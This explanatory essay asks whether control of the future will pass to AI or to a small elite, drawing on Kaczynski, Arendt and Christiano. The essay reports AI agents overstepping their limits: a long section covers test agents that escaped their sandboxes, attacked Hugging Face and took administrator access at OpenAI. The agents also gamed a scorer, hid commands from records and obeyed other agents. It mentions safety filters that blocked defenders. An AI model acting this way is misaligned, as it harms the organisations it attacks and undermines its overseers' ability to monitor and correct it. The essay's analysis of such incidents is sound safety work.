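# Whether humans will lose control of their future to AI or to a small technical elite

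## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning, coding or diagnosing an illness. A well-known argument holds that if AI came to do all such work better than people can, control over the human future would pass either to the machines or to the few people who command them, and almost everybody else would lose their say.

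The fear that machines will take control is old. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces it to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the mathematician Alan Turing later cited. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by a large panel of experts, lists Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, among those who raised it. The best-known version in which either machines or a human elite could take control comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who murdered three people and wounded many more with bombs over 17 years.

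In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski (1995) called for a revolution against industrial society. In paragraphs 172 to 174, he considered what would follow if computer scientists succeeded in building intelligent machines. The essay first appeared in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* on 19 September 1995, under the pseudonym FC. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a mostly hopeful book about people merging with their technology. He named its author only on the following page. In a dialogue in the same book, Kurzweil says he is glad Kaczynski is behind bars and that his tactics deserve punishment.

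The passage reached a wide public in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* ran *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) quoted the passage at length. He called Kaczynski's acts murderous and "criminally insane". One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy also admitted, with some difficulty, that he saw "some merit in the reasoning". Kurzweil, like Joy, took up the reasoning while condemning the acts.

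### The argument in steps

Kaczynski's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. Machines then do all the work, and human effort becomes unnecessary.
2. People either let the machines make all of their own decisions without oversight, or keep control over them.
3. Suppose that people let the machines decide. Nobody has to surrender power in a single act, and the machines don't have to grab it. People hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions give better results.
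4. In time the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make. Switching the machines off would amount to suicide, so the machines are in effective control.
5. Suppose instead that people keep control. An ordinary person may still run a car or a personal computer, but a tiny elite runs the large systems.
6. Better techniques give this elite a tighter grip on everyone else, and it no longer needs their work. The masses become "superfluous, a useless burden on the system".

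Kaczynski declines to guess what the machines would do with their control, but he describes three things an elite might do with the masses. A ruthless elite may kill them. A humane one may use propaganda, or psychological and biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until they die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may look after them, feeding everyone, giving everyone a wholesome hobby and sending anyone who is unhappy for treatment. He says people in that society might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

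The masses have no influence over which of these fates they get, because it depends entirely on the character of the elite. Kaczynski's low opinion of the kindest fate rests on his own theory that people need to set goals, work for them and reach them. A reader who doubts that theory could find a life of secure leisure acceptable and still object that people would have it only as long as someone else allowed it.

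### The premises that carry the weight

The argument assumes that the two branches cover all the possibilities, that people cannot undo their dependence on the machines, and that ordinary people are safe only as long as someone needs them.

Kaczynski's two branches are that people keep control of the machines or that machines make *all* of their own decisions, which leaves out many arrangements in between. For example, machines might run the electricity market while a parliament can overrule them. The human branch has a bigger gap. Kaczynski moves from people keeping control to a tiny elite keeping control, and his only argument is that this is already the case. There is some truth to this. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. But how capable the machines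 are doesn't determine how many people direct them.

In *Four Futures*, which the New Statesman reviewed, Peter Frase describes four automated worlds, based on whether resources are plentiful or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. In two of them, people share the benefits. The scarce and hierarchical future, which he calls "exterminism", is close to Kaczynski's ruthless elite. Joy had a different fear. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. Power would then be dispersed, and neither machines nor an elite would control very much.

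Kaczynski wrote that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities". He described mixtures of them and, in a separate paragraph, the case in which AI never arrives and machines take over only the simpler jobs. He claimed only that these outcomes were the most likely and that he could think of no plausible one that was more palatable. The idea that control will pass either to AI or to a small elite is therefore a forecast, and evidence can count against it.

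Dependence on machines is not enough to support the premise about irreversibility. A modern city cannot live without its power grid, but the grid does not govern the city, because engineers understand it and can repair or redesign it. In Kaczynski's scenario, machines govern because people have lost the competence to take the decisions back. The only remedy he then considers is switching the machines off, which would be ruinous. A society might instead take back one function at a time and leave the rest running. One could reply in his defence that competition would prevent this, because a company or an army that returned a decision to slower and worse human judgment would fall behind rivals that did not. The argument then depends on how strong that pressure would be and whether rivals could agree to relax it. When Joy raised these ideas with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered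 that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seemed at peace with the prospect, but on Kaczynski's account people lose control by getting used to such changes.

### Why rulers have needed other people

The premise about usefulness comes from the fact that rulers, armies and companies have always needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse it. A king needs soldiers who will fire and clerks who will collect taxes, and a company needs staff who turn up. When enough of them stop, orders have no effect, so leaders who know this have a reason to keep them reasonably content.

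In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished power, which arises when people act together, from violence, which relies on weapons. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, she argued, but the advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian Revolution, the arms changed hands within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle had to go to his generals and win their support with concessions. If commands had been enough, she remarked, he would not have had to leave Paris. Even slaveholders, whose slaves outnumbered them, depended on solidarity among themselves more than on superior force.

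Arendt thought one development, robot soldiers, could change this. They would take the human factor out of violence, and a single man at a push-button might then destroy anyone he liked. She also cited a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist mostly of people, which is a reason to doubt the timing of any such claim even when its reasoning is sound.

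Stead and Hobbs extend the point from soldiers to society at large. People have kept a stake in institutions through their labour, spending, military service and government work, and AI could weaken each of these. They call this "human redundancy". They add that heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, and company heads have relied on boards and senior executives. A leader with loyal AI systems could bypass these checks too. If they are right, Kaczynski's tiny elite would not be stable, because most of its members would be as dispensable as everyone else.

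One objection is that machines need people too. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz grants that somebody has to build, program and maintain military drones, so no tyrant is fully independent of other people. But he doubts that this restrains tyrants much, since a programmer or an electrician can justify doing his job far more easily than a secret policeman can justify arresting and killing dissenters. The objection also weakens if machines do everything better than people, because they will then do the maintenance too.

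In *Artificial Intelligence and Labour*, Samothrakis (2018) objects to Kaczynski and Joy on economic grounds. He argues that the spread of intelligent machines will increase the number of hours people work until machines can replace people completely and reproduce as cheaply as people do. He disputes their account of the long period before that point, but not the eventual outcome. If he is right, people would keep their economic leverage for much longer than predictions of mass unemployment suggest.

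Usefulness is neither the only thing that protects people nor a reliable protection. Many countries look after the very old and the severely ill, whose work nobody needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, thought that governments could tax robot industries and support human populations in style, "perhaps for a long while". Refusing to cooperate can also fail. Arendt herself thought that Gandhi's non-violent campaign would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler. But laws and pensions work because officials, judges and police carry them out, and those people can refuse to carry out worse policies. If machines did their jobs, the law would protect people only as far as whoever directs the machines wanted it to. The premise that usefulness protects people is therefore stronger as a claim about who enforces decisions than as a claim about wages.

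### Control, loss of control and alignment

Control of the future is the ability of people to set a society's direction and to correct it when it goes wrong. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before they discuss its loss. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals, ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

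- People can set goals, and can change them later.
- They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system on which they rely work towards compatible goals.

The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described breaks the loop at the point where people decide. They may still want the same things as before and get many of them, but they can no longer control where they are headed.

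Chin and colleagues stress that control comes in degrees and that one group can have it while another has lost it. Rule by an elite is therefore a loss of control for the majority, even though humans remain in charge. They also argue that people can lose control without AI gaining any, since disruption is enough. They say this can happen with systems far below superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Some writers object that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. That is a good objection to the idea that a single person or group directs humanity's future, but a society that can still vote out a government or withdraw a dangerous product has some control to lose.

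In discussions of AI, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. It is passive when people stop overseeing the systems. The *International AI Safety Report* describes people delegating important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds competitive pressure and strong trust as reasons for doing so. Loss of control is active when the systems' own behavior undermines oversight. The same paper concentrates on systems that seek power, because it is much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable. Active loss of control on a large enough scale would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against the will of the people who run them.

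Definitions of loss of control differ over how hard it must be to regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). It doesn't mention whether they could regain that ability. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* prefers the wording of the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Kaczynski's scenario, in which the off switch works but nobody dares to use it, meets that standard because regaining control would be "extremely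 costly".

Power concentration means that a very small group gains power that no one else can check. Stead and Hobbs count it as extreme only if it meets three conditions: AI enables one or a few actors to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A very rich company meets at most the first condition, and a repressive government that could still fall in a revolution doesn't meet the third.

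An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what it is meant to do. Whose intentions count matters a great deal, because a system can be aligned with its developer, its user, a head of state or the law, and these will sometimes conflict. Much of the concern about machines in control is that alignment will fail. Successful alignment with one ruler's intentions would remove that danger but give the ruler soldiers who never refuse, which is what Arendt worried about.

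### Four outcomes

Barrett and colleagues separate decisive loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, from accumulative loss of control, which builds up until some trigger is reached. Elites could also take control in either way, so there are four outcomes, depending on whether AI or an elite ends up in control and whether it happens quickly or gradually. Most recent cases and arguments in the debate fit somewhere among these four.

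| Who ends up in control | Suddenly | Gradually |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | AI takeover. Test case on a small scale: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Gradual disempowerment, including Kaczynski's drift into dependence; handover of authority to AI in stages |
| A few people | AI-enabled coup | Kaczynski's elite; growing control by the owners of the leading AI companies; Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War |

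An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, with little human input. OpenAI is a leading AI company, and Hugging Face hosts models and data for other developers. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. A handover is a deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI systems, and it would belong in the table's left-hand column if a government did it all at once. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to do what once required many human supporters.

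Kaczynski's scenarios belong only in the right-hand column. He expressly denied predicting that machines would seize power or that humans would voluntarily surrender it to them, and his elite needs no coup because it is already in place. The sudden outcomes and the deliberate handover are therefore additions to his argument and need separate evidence.

Estimates of how likely a small group is to rule, and of who would belong to it, apply to the whole lower row. Policy proposals can affect both rows, because keeping powerful AI in a few careful hands may make an AI takeover less likely but power concentration more likely. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War over military use, which Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot", could also move to a different column. Stead and Hobbs describe a lead in AI that one company or country builds gradually, a lead that widens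 rapidly once AI systems start to improve themselves, and an instant change of control when someone hacks the systems or takes them by policy, force or coercion. If a few companies slowly gained control, there would be less left for anyone to seize at the end.

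## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems without any human telling them to. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that the agents were its own. In a technical report the following month, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. The damage was small, but the incident left unusually detailed records of how people temporarily lost control of AI systems and regained it.

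### The test and the early warnings

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how much harm a model could do by hacking. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, because refusals would hide how well a model can hack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct access to the internet.

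Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), later examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

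Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days, and they rarely gave up.

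The same behavior had appeared two months earlier in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach, and it tried to break into a shared server to get them. On 12 May another agent left a note on that server asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May some agents were reaching the internet without permission.

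People at OpenAI saw parts of this but did not connect them. One team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a fresh copy, which inadvertently erased the messages. The leaders of the response still did not realize that agents had been cooperating, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

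### How the attack developed

Within about a day the agents had a new message board. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. A few hours later more than 50 agents were writing there. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They got past their limits by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software around them and using login credentials that people had left exposed online.

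Almost all of this effort was unnecessary. Greenblatt's summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours, by working out how ExploitGym generates its flags. OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted those flags without checking how the agents got them. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to review the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not earned in the intended way, so they spent the following days trying to defeat that check.

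An agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget took over its notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. The recipients passed parts of these on to other agents. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, pressing them to risk their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. But agents also blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

Hugging Face became a target because it hosts data from tests like this one. An agent found working credentials for the site on 10 July, and early the next morning it found a way to extract files from the company's servers. By that afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According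 to an account quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to such tests.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been after the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues analysed the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked so as to fool it. They also found that many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The aim of fooling the scorer is more worrying for human control than that of stealing answers, because an agent that learns to do so weakens the means by which people judge all of its work, not just one task.

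The chains of thought also show that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, a message it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

### Who noticed and what they stopped

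The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Nobody knows why, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process, which they could not identify, killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its staff then asked leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on their own machines. Hugging Face told the police and published its account on 16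 July, still without knowing whose model had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

On 19 July, an alert about a separate attack led OpenAI to its own agents. Since 13 July, agents had been working their way into OpenAI's research network, and they had gained full administrator access to one of its computing clusters. On 20 July, the security team found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so during its own response. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

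OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had carried their messages. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It found another version from that family running on 29 July.

OpenAI could therefore still stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. The failure was in sensing what was happening, which is the start of the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe. The company already had software that scans chains of thought for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

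The agents put up little resistance when Hugging Face cut them off. Some noticed that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. But OpenAI's earlier repairs had not lasted. They closed individual routes without changing the training that had led agents to look for them. After the clean-up of 5 and 6 July, agents found a new way onto the internet by 8 July, and the research model behind most of them had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

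*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a scale that Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 for ranking cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to end. A deviation does little harm and is easy to end. Bounded loss of control does serious harm, but people can still end it. Strict loss of control is harmful and lasting. The July incident is near the mild end of the scale, mainly because the agents' goals in the systems they broke into were so limited.

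The people who dealt with the incident depended on AI at nearly every stage. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The researchers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they found no case of it. They say the work would have been infeasible in the time they had without AI. OpenAI wants its monitoring systems to eventually be able to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Kaczynski's drift begins with this kind of dependence. People still made the decisions, but they relied partly on summaries that they could only spot-check.

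### Who investigated OpenAI

OpenAI invited the outside researchers and set the terms of their work. They spent six days at the company, unpaid but with free use of its models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI let them examine only a narrow range of dates. That range excluded the training incidents in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network. The researchers had no mandate to judge the company's safeguards, trace how training had produced the behavior, or find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

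OpenAI could also remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. They state that, apart from the cases they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their wording, though they stand by their findings. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for very restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary.

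Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris Worm, a self-copying program from 1988 that also began as an experiment and escaped. He suspects that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. OpenAI ran the agents, held nearly all the evidence and decided who could see it. The incident therefore involved not only a loss of control over machines but also one company's control over what everyone else could learn about that loss.

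### The pauses and the other incidents of 2026

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run. It moved staff to security and alignment work and accepted what it called significant cost and delay. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August.

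Another pause followed within a month. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses that involve tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

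These pauses are evidence that a company can slow down despite competition. However, they came after the failures, and OpenAI alone decided when each pause would end.

Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the case closest to OpenAI's. Wijk and colleagues also point to reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, including an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

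| Date in 2026 | Developer | What happened | Who found or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | About 700 agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| From April | Anthropic | Models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| By August | Companies other than OpenAI | Agents behaved in unsanctioned ways during cyber tests | UK AI Security Institute |
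| Summer | OpenAI | Agents probed US government websites | OpenAI disclosed it in September |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent in training evaded an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI, which stopped the run |

The public knows about most of these cases because the developer chose to disclose them. The Hugging Face attack is an exception, since its victim was able to detect it and had a reason to publish. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

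### What the incident is evidence of

Paul Christiano is an AI researcher who sits on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI but speaks for himself. According to Christiano and Wiblin's introduction to his 2026 Hinton Lectures, he thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. Two main escalations were missing: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The incident is part of his wider case that a takeover could come within a few years.

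The records support much of the comparison. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with almost any goal to gather resources and avoid interference because doing so helps them reach it. The agents also learned to run one command while the record showed another. By the end, they had administrator control of a cluster that supported OpenAI's research.

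There is also good evidence that neither of the two escalations occurred. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about altering records were always trying to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned fooling people. Greenblatt adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst examples was a misleading description attached to malicious code. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But the agents had a narrow goal and no one was trying to stop them, and nobody has established what they would have done if a person had tried to halfway through.

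An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the agents did not act of their own volition but used tactics they had learned in training, where cheating that went unnoticed earned a reward. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, with the usual safeguards off. The two writers, who claim no special expertise in AI, compare the incident to a test flight that pushes a prototype to its limits, and think it reveals little about products in normal use. They worry more about what people will do with such tools. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues, from the point of view of security staff, that the speed and autonomy were new but the techniques were not.

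OpenAI's own results support much of this. Cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as one would expect if training rewarded them. When OpenAI later reran such tests with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by more than a hundredfold.

However, the essay goes too far in claiming that every prominent incident took place in a setting designed to test a model's limits. The agent that tried to break into a server on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet. Weak safeguards may also matter most in internal work, since companies use their newest models there first.

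The disagreement about volition matters less than it seems to, because people could lose control of a system through its learned habits as well as through its wishes. The more useful disagreement is over what training will do next. If training taught these tactics, developers may be able to train them away, and OpenAI is now rewarding models that stop safely when a task is broken. But training could also teach agents to treat human overseers as another obstacle, if getting around them earned more reward. The July incident shows that training can produce these tactics by accident, but it gives no direct evidence that agents will learn to treat their overseers this way.

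Research on older systems is also inconclusive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. It rated the overall evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. The rating is not an estimate of probability. Six properties, including strategic deception and reward hacking (earning a reward in an unintended way), received the same rating. The evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves and spread was contradictory, and the evidence on whether they understand their own situation slightly suggested that they do not.

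The review covers only systems from before the middle of 2025 and omits passive loss of control. Its most common criticism is that results from artificial experiments may not apply to the real world. Two studies of reward hacking agreed, but neither had confirmed that the behavior arises under natural conditions. The July incident provides some of the missing evidence, because agents trying to cheat on a test attacked a real company's live systems. However, it is a single case with safeguards switched off, and it was not a controlled experiment.

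The review adds that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. Much of the best evidence may then have to come from accidents, and outsiders can use it only if the companies responsible let them see the records.

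## Paul Christiano's argument that AI systems could seize power

The Hugging Face attack is one piece of evidence in a larger argument that Christiano made in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures over three nights in Toronto. The AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosts the series. Kaczynski expected people to hand control to machines gradually, whereas Christiano thinks machines might take it. He opened the lectures by saying that he saw a high risk of this within three years.

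According to Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. He did not speak for the board in Toronto. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, which he still advises. His main job is running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit looking for a theoretical way to align AI in case today's methods fail.

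Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, warned a workshop that his talk was "a little bit on the crazier end". Most of the theory is old. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The amount of evidence Christiano can point to has also changed.

When Christiano joined the foundation's board in September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Some readers thought the seat would compromise him. One wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with low integrity. Christiano told readers that he owns no OpenAI shares. Another reader found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. A board seat gives him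 a reason to speak more gently about AI companies, so it doesn't easily explain why he has become more alarmed.

Christiano calls something a takeover only if anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he would still call it one if everyone survived, because people would no longer govern themselves.

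### AI that does AI research

Christiano's argument starts with AI companies' plan to automate their own research. Once AI can do all of that research, each improvement produces more and better automated researchers to work on the next one. In his September statement, Christiano estimates that the first six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's forecast ranges from several months to several years.

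In the second lecture, he also said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, there could be billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). This extrapolation holds only if the trend continues.

Whether the research loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI supplies the effort, each doubling takes less time than the one before when *r* is above 1, and more time when *r* is below 1. Experiments also need computer chips, which better software doesn't supply, so a company could have millions of automated researchers and too few computers for their experiments. People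 who doubt fast self-improvement usually cite these two limits. Christiano accepts that both are real. He calls the evidence very uncertain and says only that it suggests the loop might be strong enough to overcome them.

Two recent developments influenced Christiano's view, the first of them in mathematics. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited hundreds of results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. He told his Toronto audience that October's advances surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning.

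Mathematicians and proof-checking programs can often confirm a proof without running an experiment, but a new way of training a model has to be tried, sometimes at great expense. Christiano conceded that machine learning is "messier" and more limited by computing power, but pointed out that it also attracts far more money and attention. The maths results are therefore good evidence that AI can do difficult research, but weaker evidence that AI research will speed up to the same degree.

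The second development is a possible speedup in AI research itself. In his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Christiano said that reports from Anthropic and METR were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months. That figure already includes the slowing effect of harder problems and scarce chips, which makes it the most direct evidence he has. But much of the data is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't see all of it. The public benchmark data agrees with it, but Christiano described that data as very noisy. Mowshowitz thought the report only confirmed what the published trends and the companies' staff had already indicated. A single doubling also doesn't show that *r* is above 1, since progress can speed up for a while and then level off.

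Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue is a poor measure of research speed, because customers take time to change how they work. But the gap between progress and revenue matters to the best-known rival account of AI, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. They argue that the outside world limits how fast this can happen, because many kinds of knowledge come only from trying things in real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences and rules are strict.

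Christiano's answer, which Patel (2026) summarises in *Paul Christiano*, is that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He also expects superintelligence to learn well from experience once deployed. If so, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't protect anyone, because the dangerous systems would first appear inside the companies that build them. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit is a better reason to expect slow economic transformation than slow progress in software and hacking, where an AI system can test ideas with few resources.

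Christiano's dates are harder to defend than his account of the loop. He told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, which leaves very little time for companies to automate their research and for the loop to speed up. He says the most obvious error in his past forecasts was expecting progress to be slower than it was. That is a reason not to dismiss short timelines, but it doesn't support any particular date.

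### Why training could set AI against human control

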